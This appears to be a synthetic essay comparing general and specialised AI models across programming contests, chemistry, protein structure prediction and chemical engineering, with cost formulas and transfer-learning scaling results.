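OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, which no human team did, and would have come first. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental reasoning model solved the last after nine submissions. OpenAI says that it did not train either model specifically for the contest, but this does not mean that they had little training in programming.

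In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat 12 of the world's best human programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, an event that OpenAI sponsored. In the division for exact solutions, it solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Two hours into the contest, it had not solved two of the problems despite several attempts. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 inside a small program that let it use more computing power.

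In AtCoder's other division, contestants look for the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem whose highest possible score is unknown. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak narrowly beat an OpenAI model there. A year later OpenAI won easily, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

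Specialised methods still work well in programming contests, despite these results from general models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes a hand-built method much like OpenAI's old one. The method groups programs by behaviour, ranks them and submits them in turn. With it, gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems.

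Nvidia then added contest training, using 22,000 selected problems to prepare a small and a large model (Ginsburg, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). Training raised the small model's score on the 2025 olympiad by 161 points, from 130 to 291. A procedure that repeatedly writes, tests and corrects programs added another 177 points, bringing the score to 468, above the gold line of 438.3. Even after thorough training, a strategy designed by people was very useful for a model this size.

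For the 2026 olympiad, Nvidia built a version of the large model specifically for the contest and ran it during the event, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the human contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold medal cutoff was 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the same figure for Xu. Ginsburg believes this was the first time an AI system had beaten the top human on a set of olympiad problems.

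The Nvidia and OpenAI systems won different contests in 2026, so their results can't show which approach is better. But hand-built strategies were evidently still useful after o3, even though o3 had succeeded without most of them. Nvidia also specialised models that already had broad training, as OpenAI had done with o1-ioi.

### What happened to separate coding models

Developers also specialise models for everyday programming. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (OpenAI, 2025) describes as GPT-5.2 further optimised for programming tasks with many steps. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a successor with a wider purpose, which combines the coding skills of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of the general GPT-5.2.

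In March 2026 OpenAI put these coding skills into its main model, GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4* says OpenAI chose the version number partly "to simplify the choice between models when using Codex", which here means its programming tool. It adds that combining coding with office work and computer use matters most on long tasks, where a model has to use several tools. Willison (2026) quotes Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, as saying that since GPT-5.4 "there's no separate coding line anymore". GPT-5.5 had no Codex version, and The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* calls GPT-5.3-Codex the last standalone Codex model.

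OpenAI's own test results suggest how much the separate models had gained:

| Model | Type | SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | GDPval (professional tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 55.6% | 62.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Coding | 56.4% | 64.0% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Coding | 56.8% | 77.3% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.7% | 75.1% | 83.0% |

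In the fairest comparison, GPT-5.2's coding version scored only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.2 itself on one programming test and 1.8 points higher on the other. The general GPT-5.4 was slightly behind GPT-5.3-Codex on command-line work but well ahead on professional tasks. A company has little reason to maintain a separate coding model if its general model codes almost as well.

The main coding models were merged with general models, whereas Drexler had forecast separately developed services. But the merger doesn't show that coding needs less specialised practice, because that practice may have moved into the training of the main model. OpenAI's stated reasons for the merger are convenience and wider usefulness, and it has not published what keeping the models separate would have cost.

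Some specialised models survived where speed mattered. In February 2026 OpenAI released a smaller coding model that produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on suitable hardware (*Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*, 2026). Microsoft presented its own programming models in November. That same week OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which both serve its programming tool and general office work. According to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), Sol came close to Astra on a test of software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task, by OpenAI's figures. OpenAI still offers different models for different jobs, but these two can both program and differ in price and in how hard a task they suit.

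### When nobody has specified the right answer

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because a judge with hidden tests can score millions of attempts. But the tests must be thorough enough to reject wrong programs. Li and colleagues found that in earlier collections of problems, 30 to 60 per cent of the programs accepted as correct were wrong. They reduced this to 4 per cent in their own collection, partly by adding tests.

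Some ordinary software work can be checked in the same way. OpenAI tested its models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, without a special strategy for choosing answers. The o3 model scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, so its advantage extended beyond contests. But the people who prepared the set had tried to remove problems with unclear descriptions, because a test can't grade answers to them fairly. GDPval, the test of professional tasks in the table, also uses well-specified work.

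Customers often don't know what they want until they see it. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex describes a test in which two models built a web page for a subscription product. The newer model showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price without being told to. OpenAI presents this as a sensible default for a vague request, and many companies would agree, but a company whose customers had complained about unexpected yearly bills might not. Both versions of the page would work, so an automatic test could not choose between them unless somebody had first decided how to show the price.

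OpenAI also reports that people using GPT-5.3-Codex were happier because it understood their intentions better and asked fewer clarifying questions. OpenAI bases this on a researcher's analysis of usage logs from early testing, which used simple text-matching rules that the model had written. This is weak evidence that the finished software met people's needs. A model may also ask fewer questions because it guesses more often, and a wrong guess may go unnoticed until the software is in use.

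## General and specialised AI models in chemistry and protein structure

A contest judge can test a program in seconds. Chemists can do some checks as quickly, such as counting the carbon atoms in a proposed molecule, but they usually have to run a reaction to find out whether it works. Chemical information also comes in several forms: ordinary prose, notation for molecules, and lists of where atoms sit in space. Developers have tried general models, general models with extra chemistry training, and purely specialised models.

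### What general models can do

ChemBench, a chemistry benchmark that Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, has more than 2,700 questions, most of them multiple choice. Nineteen chemists answered a selection and could search the web for some of them. OpenAI's o1 got 64 per cent of the questions right and GPT-4o got 61 per cent. The best models did better on average than the best chemist in the group. Galactica, which Meta had trained on scientific text, scored well below the leading general models, but it dated from 2022, so its age may explain the gap more than its specialisation does.

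The models were bad at predicting how many signals a molecule would give in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method for identifying substances. The number depends on the molecule's symmetry. They did little better than chance at predicting which of two molecules a chemist would prefer. Their stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right.

Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because the model can often eliminate the wrong options. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) therefore wrote 816 short-answer questions for *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*. Most of them present molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogen left out.

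Models that reason at length before answering got 50 to 57 per cent of these questions right, compared with 3 to 7 per cent for models that answer straight away. GPT-4o correctly counted the carbon atoms in a molecule only 4 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved when Runcie and colleagues let it reason for longer, up to a point. Developers had mostly used mathematics and programming problems to teach models to reason, so the better results look like transfer from those fields to chemistry. But the companies do not publish their training data, which may have included chemistry problems.

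SMILES is still an obstacle. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, gave ten models 203 hard questions, mainly in organic chemistry. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8 per cent, against 36.3 per cent for human experts. Differences in how well the models handled SMILES accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation in their total scores. On simpler questions, reasoning models predicted a compound's properties correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but no model could turn more than 57 per cent of common names into SMILES, a task ordinary chemistry software does almost perfectly.

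All of those models date from 2025. A later model, GPT-5.2, scored 77 per cent on the olympiad-style problems in *FrontierScience* (2026) but 25 per cent on its research problems. Models did better in chemistry than in physics or biology. *LabOPBench* (2026) includes 142 questions on interpreting laboratory measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on NMR, at just under 50 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best on one kind of mass spectrometry, at just under 60 per cent. General models have therefore not mastered chemistry, even though they outscored the chemists on ChemBench.

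### ether0, a general model with chemistry training

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a chemistry model called ether0 by training a general language model on chemistry problems. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe how they started from Mistral-Small-24B, which has 24 billion parameters, and trained it on 640,730 problems. The problems cover 375 tasks, such as changing a molecule to make it more soluble, finding a molecule that fits a formula or predicting what a molecule smells like.

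Most of the training was reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6, so training makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely.

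When all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns almost nothing. That could happen with up to 90 per cent of the problems in a batch. FutureHouse dealt with this in several steps:

1. It first trained the model to imitate 14,021 examples of chemical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a general model. Many of them ended in wrong answers, because R1 succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on many tasks. Their purpose was to give the model a way of reasoning to start from.
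2. It made seven specialists by reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few related ones. It also set aside problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't, and returned to them more often.
3. It trained a single model to imitate the specialists' correct answers.
4. It gave this model more reinforcement learning on all the tasks together, using 384 processors for four days.

The single model became slightly worse than the specialists at some tasks in the third step but recovered in the fourth. It ended up matching or beating each specialist in its own area. The extra training makes this an imperfect test, but sharing one model among related chemistry tasks evidently did no lasting harm.

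On tasks where the model has to write out a molecule, ether0 beat general models such as o1 and Claude, two families of models built for chemistry, and four human contractors who had drawing software but no internet. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1 per cent, slightly less than o1 with 52.2. (The general models are from early 2025, so ether0 might not beat today's.)

ether0 learned from far fewer reactions than the Molecular Transformer, a small model built only to predict the products of reactions. The Molecular Transformer scored 64.1 per cent on FutureHouse's test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, while ether0 reached 70 per cent after 46,000. Part of the difference could be because ether0 had trained on reactions from the same collection as the test. So Narayanan and colleagues also trained the Molecular Transformer from scratch on the roughly 60,000 reactions in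 their own collection. It never scored above 30 per cent, a mark ether0 passed after training on a tenth as many reactions.

This is good evidence that a general model needs fewer examples when it specialises. It doesn't show that the general route needs less data overall, because the count leaves out the enormous amount of text already used to train Mistral's model. Training ether0 also involved the specialist model. When ether0 proposed a reaction for making a given molecule, the Molecular Transformer predicted the product, and ether0 was rewarded only if the prediction matched that molecule.

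Specialising also damaged some of the model's general abilities. ether0 can no longer hold a conversation or follow ordinary instructions as Mistral's model could, and FutureHouse doesn't expect it to do well in inorganic chemistry.

### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape can take months of laboratory work, and DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict it from the letters.

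AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose that in most species a protein has a positively charged amino acid at position 12 and a negatively charged one at position 85. If the charges are reversed in the species where position 12 has changed, the two positions probably touch, because a change at one had to be matched by a change at the other. AlphaFold 2 therefore begins by finding related proteins in other species and lining up their sequences.

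Its neural network then builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It revises the entries three positions at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece and moves the pieces into place, using calculations that do not depend on which way the protein is facing. The network then repeats the process a few times, starting each time from its previous result.

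DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the public Protein Data Bank and on protein sequences of unknown structure. This specialised model therefore depended on decades of other people's laboratory work, as a chemical engineering student does. Training took a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors.

In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict protein structures that have not yet been published. A prediction's score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For example, percentages of 60, 80, 95 and 100 give a score of about 84. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and researchers informally regard 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

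Programs of this kind can be much less accurate without related sequences. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenDDE, a newer folding program, on 334 proteins. Its TM-score was 0.938 with related sequences and 0.438 without them. The TM-score runs from 0 to 1 and is usually above 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. OpenDDE's database had no cut-off date, so it may have contained sequences that nobody had when the proteins were new.

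### Protein language models

Developers train protein language models with a method borrowed from text, hiding some of the letters in a protein sequence and having the model fill them in. To do this well, the model has to learn which positions vary together, which is much of what AlphaFold gets from lining up sequences. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes models that learned implicit rules of folding from hundreds of millions of sequences. ESMFold adds a folding network to such a model and doesn't need to search for related proteins. On the same 334 proteins it scored 0.869.

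Protein language models fall between the specialist and the general learner. They have broad training within their subject. Developers can adapt them to predict a protein's shape, its function or the effect of a mutation, but users cannot ask them questions in English.

### How close general models come

Liu and colleagues also asked four chat models to give, without tools, the positions of a protein's main carbon atoms. They compared the answers with a random walk, a chain of the same length as the protein that follows a random path. The table shows average TM-scores for three groups of 60 proteins, taken from two existing benchmarks and from structures published in early 2025.

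| System | FoldBench | CASP16 | Structures from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.147 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.197 | 0.187 | 0.162 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.213 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.224 | 0.198 |
| ESMFold | 0.841 | 0.750 | 0.902 |

By this test, no general language model comes close to the specialised models in late 2026. But general models can infer a surprising amount from a protein's letters when asked for a different kind of answer. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, tested several models on 12 proteins with no close relative among structures published before June 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly labelled 76 per cent of positions as part of a spiral, a strand or neither, while always giving the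 most common answer would score 57 per cent. It also named pairs of positions that are far apart in the sequence but touch in the folded protein, and 37 per cent of these were correct, compared with 2 per cent by chance.

In another test, researchers changed a single letter in an enzyme's sequence. Fable 5.2 called the enzyme active in only 3 of 58 cases where the change hit a position the enzyme needs to work, and in all 58 where a similar change hit some other position. Nobody measured whether the altered enzymes worked, so the test shows only that the model's answers depend on the right letters. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did far worse on most of these tests.

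Mungall and Joachimiak did not run AlphaFold on their proteins, but they cite a study in which 13 general models ranked variants of a protein by how well each variant would work. The best general model beat most of the specialist predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialists. General models are therefore catching up with specialists at interpreting protein sequences, though they have barely started to produce structures.

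Liu and colleagues' own system, Calpha, tries to add the missing ability to a general model. It feeds information from a protein language model to Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model that can switch on an attached, ready-made folding network. Calpha scored 0.808 on the full set of 334 proteins. A similar system without the chat model scored 0.822, so the chat model had not improved the folding. Protein training also lowered Qwen's score on a general knowledge test from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues hope that reasoning in words will improve the predicted shape, for example by using what scientists have written about a protein, but they have not tested this yet.

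### Tests in chemical engineering

A model that works well on molecules may be poor at problems involving chemical plants. *A large language model system for the field of chemical engineering technology* (2025) describes chemistry models as ineffective at process simulation and equipment design.

In *CRAFTS*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) test whether AI systems can build simulations of chemical processes. A system receives a request in English, often with a diagram, for a process that might include a mixer, a heater, a reactor, a separator and a compressor that returns unused gas to the start. It must produce a simulation that runs and passes every check, including whether the equipment is properly connected and whether the equations have a solution.

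CRAFTS divides the work among seven roles, roughly as Drexler proposed. Versions of the open model Qwen fill all seven, and Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on material from 368 example cases. They then tested the system on 82 other cases.

| Set-up | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| CRAFTS, with three fine-tuned roles | 91.5% |
| CRAFTS, without fine-tuning | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 mini in every role | 54.9% |
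| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in every role | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, coordinated by OpenAI's agent software | 79.3% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped Qwen. The comparison with general models is weaker evidence, because the test came from the team that built CRAFTS and none of the rivals was its maker's best model. GPT-5 mini's score also rose from 54.9 to 79.3 per cent when different software coordinated the roles, a larger change than the remaining gap between it and CRAFTS. A simulation can also run without being what the customer wanted. CRAFTS scored about 0.8 out of 1 for how well its equipment and connections matched a reference design.

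Zhang and colleagues also removed the written guidance on chemical engineering that they had given the system, and it then completed none of the 82 requests. A model may have been trained on a lot of text about chemical plants and still need the rules of a particular simulator. Fine-tuning can supply those rules, but so can documentation and examples. *Context is all you need* (2026) describes agents that use these to build process models in the language of another simulator, Chemasim.

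Showing that AI speeds up design is easier than showing that it designs well. Tian, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *From Text to Simulation* that their team of AI agents cut design time by 89 per cent compared with three experts working manually.

### General models that use specialist programs

A general chat model that can't predict how a protein folds can still run a program that can. A biologist might ask whether a mutation is likely to disturb the site where another molecule attaches to a protein. The chat model would look up the protein's sequence and run the folding program, which doesn't have to understand the biologist's question. It would then measure the distance between the mutation and the site in the predicted structure and compare the result with published experiments.

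Engineers have built similar systems for chemical plants. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026), in *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, connected a language model to a commercial simulator so that people can run it with plain-language instructions. Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, goes further by giving one general agent programs for calculating everything from reactions to site layout, along with short instruction files for each task. The agent writes and revises the design, while ordinary programs do the calculations and check that the documents agree with one another.

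In a demonstration, AI agents turned a written task into a preliminary plant design for $224 in model fees. No independent engineer has reviewed the design. When Schweidtmann planted faults in the files, the automatic checks detected only the kinds they had rules for.

Schweidtmann earlier favoured a team of specialised agents, one for each discipline, but switched to a single general agent, partly because such teams often fail to coordinate. He says only a controlled comparison could show which works better. In both designs, specialist programs do the calculations. It is still disputed whether the part that directs them should be general, but the case for generality is strong because requests arrive in ordinary language and each one needs a different combination of programs.

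A general model that uses specialised programs as tools can choose the wrong program or set it up badly. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test based on simulations of water chemistry because it is unclear when tools make answers more reliable. A general model can also influence a folding program only through the inputs it accepts. For example, the model cannot pass on a scientist's knowledge that a protein changes shape in acid if the program has no setting for acidity.

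### Why the results differ so much

The form of the answer explains part of the pattern. Rotating a protein changes every coordinate in its file but not the protein itself. AlphaFold is designed to handle this, while a chat model has to keep hundreds of written numbers consistent. SMILES has a milder version of the problem, because CCO and OCC both represent ethanol. When Runcie and colleagues asked o3-mini for the distance between two atoms in a molecule, it did much worse if they had written the molecule in an unusual order. The chemistry was the same, but the usual order probably appears more often in the model's training data.

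Familiarity with the material is a second factor. Textbooks, exam papers and their solutions are common on the internet, which helps explain why general models do well on ChemBench and on olympiad problems. Lists of atomic coordinates are public too, but people rarely discuss them number by number, so reading about proteins gives little practice in placing atoms.

The third factor is whether developers can check answers exactly and with little effort. AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured structures. ether0 improved most on tasks where a program could mark any molecule it proposed, including correct ones nobody had thought of. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the variety of correct answers let it explore without memorising them, although it also trained on far more problems of this type.

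Without such a check, neither scale nor longer reasoning seems to help much. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) tested how well general models predict the outcomes of reactions. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 52 per cent across eight reaction classes, and several models scored close to 50 in nearly every class, as they would by guessing between two equally common answers. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting, 64 at the middle one and 62 at the highest.

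## When learning generally first costs less

FutureHouse needed fairly few reactions to train ether0, partly because it started from a model Mistral had already trained. Whether training a general model first saves resources overall depends on how many other projects also build on that model.

### The break-even point

Let *G* be the cost of training a general learner, *s* the cost of specialising it in one domain, and *S* the cost of building a specialist in that domain from nothing. For *n* domains, the general route costs *G* + *ns* and separate specialists cost *nS*. If *S* is larger than *s*, the general route is cheaper when

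*n* > *G*/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose *G* is 1,000, *s* is 5 and *S* is 55. The general route then saves 50 per domain, so its total is lower when there are more than 20 domains.

| Domains | General route | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,005 | 55 |
| 10 | 1,050 | 550 |
| 20 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 40 | 1,200 | 2,200 |

A developer has to pay *G* before knowing *n*. One who plans for 40 domains but finds customers in only 15 will have spent 1,075, when 15 specialists would have cost 825. Someone who downloads a model that another company has already trained pays only *s*, so the general route is cheaper from the first domain, although somebody still had to pay the 1,000.

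The formula assumes that both routes reach the same standard, which they often don't. Comparing only the costs of a general model that plays decent chess and an engine that beats every grandmaster would be misleading, because the engine plays much better. The formula also treats *G* as fixed, although a model that covers more domains may need to be larger.

### The cost of use

A large general model usually costs more per answer than a small specialist. With 40 domains, learning generally first saves 1,000, but an extra cost of 0.001 per use would cancel that saving after a million uses. This worry is realistic, since running a language model typically costs much more over its life than pretraining it did, according to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

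Developers can restore the saving through *distillation*, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of the large one (the teacher). Ordinary training text shows only which word came next. The teacher's outputs include a probability for every possible next word, so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. This extra information is one common explanation for why distillation works, though researchers still disagree about the reason.

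Suppose distilling a student costs 5 per domain, and the student performs as well as a specialist built from nothing and costs the same to run. Forty students cost 200, so the general route still saves 800, however often people use the students. Distillation is worthwhile in any domain with more than 5,000 uses, because 5,000 uses of the large model cost 5 more than 5,000 uses of the student.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation was more efficient only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training stayed below a limit that rises with the student's size. For a developer who wants one small model and has no teacher, training the small model directly is more efficient, because training a teacher would take a lot of extra compute for the sake of one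 student.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student if the student lacks the capacity to imitate it. With enough data or computing, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. All the students in these experiments learned from general English web text, so the results are only indirect evidence about distilling a specialist in chemistry or law.

### Sharing examples between tasks

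Data can be scarcer than computing power. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) worked out how many examples a learner needs when it learns several related tasks together.

Take a neural network that learns to recognise handwritten characters, with each character as a separate task. The early layers turn an image into a few features, such as strokes and curves, and all the tasks share them. The last layer combines the features differently for each character. Baxter proved that the number of examples needed for each of *n* tasks grows roughly as

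*a* + *b*/*n*

Here *a* is roughly what one task would need if the learner already had the right features, and *b* is the effort of finding them, which the tasks share. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 10,000, the numbers are:

| Tasks | Examples per task | Total when learned together | Total when learned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 101,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

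In the earlier formula, *G* is *b*, *s* is *a*, and *S* is *a* + *b*. The break-even point is therefore *b*/*b*, or 1, so sharing saves resources once there are two or more tasks. In the earlier example, a saving required more than 20 domains, because general training used 20 times the resources it saved in any one domain. That example is probably closer to a language model than Baxter's best case is, because much of what a broadly trained model learns doesn't help in a given domain.

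The result depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks come at random from one fixed family, and a single set of features suits nearly all of them. If there are no shared features to find, *b* is zero and extra tasks don't help.
- The learner can find good features. Baxter counts examples and ignores how much computing the search takes.
- The formula leaves out constants and the required accuracy. Halving the permitted gap between performance in training and on new cases takes about four times as many examples.
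- The guarantee covers average performance. If the average error over all tasks is at most 5 per cent, as many as a quarter of the tasks could still have an error of 20 per cent or more.

Baxter's formula gives an upper limit on the number of examples needed, but for one simple class of networks he also proved that no learning method could manage with far fewer.

A learner that has already seen enough tasks should need only about *a* examples, or 100 here, to learn a new task from the same family. The proof requires a number of tasks proportional to *b*, which could mean thousands, but that seems pessimistic. In an experiment Baxter describes, a network with several hundred thousand adjustable numbers learned features from 400 Japanese characters, and these features were good enough to classify about 2,600 other characters.

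The mathematics fits the student who learns about heat and then needs only a short lesson on oxygen. Researchers have to measure which real subjects belong to the same family, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

### How much Python English text can replace

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, an early measurement from OpenAI, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. They trained some only on Python and others on English text and then Python. They then calculated how much more Python the Python-only models would have needed to predict new Python code as well as the others did.

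When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

*D*<sub>T</sub> = 19,000 × *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>0.18</sup> × *N*<sup>0.38</sup>

*D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D*<sub>T</sub> is the number of additional characters of Python that would have helped as much as the text pretraining did.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, *D*<sub>F</sub><sup>0.18</sup> is about 9.7 and *N*<sup>0.38</sup> is about 774. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives about 142 million characters, or 475 times the Python the model was trained on. In a graph in the paper, the figure for the same case is about 1,000 times, so the formula is only a rough guide.

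The benefit shrinks as the amount of Python increases. With 3 million characters of Python, the formula gives a multiplier of 72 instead of 475. The benefit grows with model size, and making the model 10 times larger helps about as much as fine-tuning on 100 times more Python.

Pretraining on a closer subject helps more. When half the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, the fitted formula gives a multiplier of about 1,800 in the same example, nearly four times the multiplier for text alone.

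Pretraining reduced the amount of Python needed, but not the total amount of data. The text collection held 24 billion characters, so in the first example about 170 characters of English replaced each character of Python. This is useful when English is plentiful and Python is scarce.

Pretraining could also do harm. When there was plenty of Python to learn from, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, ended up worse at it if they had learned English first. Hernandez and colleagues call this *ossification*, because the models seemed unable to adapt fully to the new material. They compare the models to athletes who start late and have bad habits to unlearn. They didn't try hard to find training settings that would fix the problem, and thought large models might behave differently.

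These results cover one target language and come from models far smaller than today's. They measure how well a model predicts code, which is related to, but different from, writing programs that work.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies broadly confirm that general data helps most when data from the target domain is scarce. They also suggest that it can stop helping sooner than one might expect from the success of general models.

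In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models of 200 million to 3.8 billion parameters on code alone. They repeated the whole set twice with natural-language text mixed in, once as 30 per cent of the data and once as 70 per cent.

The text helped small models that had little code to learn from. For a model with 940 million parameters, training on code alone was better at every amount of code considered. Luo and colleagues compared models that had seen equal amounts of code, so the mixed models did worse at this size despite having the text as well. The text's clearest benefit appears at 31.6 million parameters, smaller than any model they report training, so it seems to rest on their fitted curves.

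Unlike the models in the 2021 experiment, these were trained on text and code together instead of one after the other. The test also measured only how well they predicted code. A customer who describes a program in English needs a model that has learned English, even if learning it makes the model slightly worse at predicting code.

Other kinds of data can help with code. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models whose developers had published what they trained on. Models with more mathematics in their data improved faster on programming tests, while those with more books and encyclopedia articles improved more slowly. The estimated benefit of mathematics was larger than that of code itself, which is hard to believe. Some of the models had both removed from their data, so the two effects are difficult to separate. Hamidieh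 and colleagues call their estimates associations, but they also trained new models on the mixtures they expected to be best and worst, and the models ranked as predicted.

The most direct test of when to start from a general model comes from human languages. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) compared a multilingual model fine-tuned on one language with a model trained on that language from scratch. With 2 billion parameters, the fine-tuned model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. This point would probably move if the general model had trained for longer or on a different mixture.

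At half a million tokens per long textbook, 144 billion tokens is nearly 300,000 textbooks, and chemical engineering almost certainly has less text than that. If other subjects behave like languages, a developer who wants a model of chemical engineering should start from a general one, while a developer with enormous amounts of code could reasonably either do the same or train from scratch.

### When one subject gets in the way of another

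A French speaker learning English might say "I play of the cello", because French puts "of the" before the instrument. Researchers who study language learning call this *negative transfer* (*I play of the cello*, 2026). *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) uses the term for knowledge from pretraining that makes a model worse at the task it learns next.

Suppose two tasks share one adjustable number. The first task works best when the number is 2 and the second when it is 6. Training on both may settle on 4, which suits neither. A larger model has more adjustable numbers, so it can more easily keep the tasks separate. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists this kind of conflict as one cause of negative transfer. Another cause is imbalance, where a task with far more data dominates the training.

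Longpre and colleagues measured how training on one language affects a model's learning of another. A model trained on one language alone reached a certain standard after 42 billion tokens. If a second language neither helped nor hindered, a model trained half on each would need 84 billion tokens to reach the same standard in the first. For pairs written in different scripts, the average score was −0.39, which by the paper's formula means about 100 billion tokens. Half of those are in the first language, so the model would need about 8 billion more tokens of that language than if it were trained on it alone.

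Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the comparison. When one language helped another, the second didn't always help the first. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) found a similar imbalance when training on three tasks together, which harmed mathematical reasoning but not the other two.

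Enlarging the model reduces the interference but requires more computing. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages with the same performance takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total, or 32 per cent less data per language. Training takes about 3.84 times as much computing, only 4 per cent less than training four separate models, and each answer takes roughly 40 per cent more computing because the model is larger. Sharing one model among these languages is therefore worthwhile when text is scarce but not when computing is.

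### The cases side by side

The entries below are rough judgements about the cases in earlier sections. "Who pays *G*" means who bears the cost of the general learning.

| Case | Shared structure | Data | Feedback | Domains | Who pays *G* | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert ant navigation | Same geometry on every trip | Few trips per ant | Survival, over generations | One | Nobody | Built-in skill, plus learned places |
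| People reading code | Logic and planning | Years of practice | Fast | Many | Ancestors, families, schools | General; no evolved rival |
| Chemical engineering | Same laws in many industries | Textbooks, measurements | Slow, sometimes dangerous | Many | Earlier generations, families, schools | General; no evolved rival |
| Chess | Little use elsewhere | Unlimited practice games | Exact | One | AI companies | Specialist |
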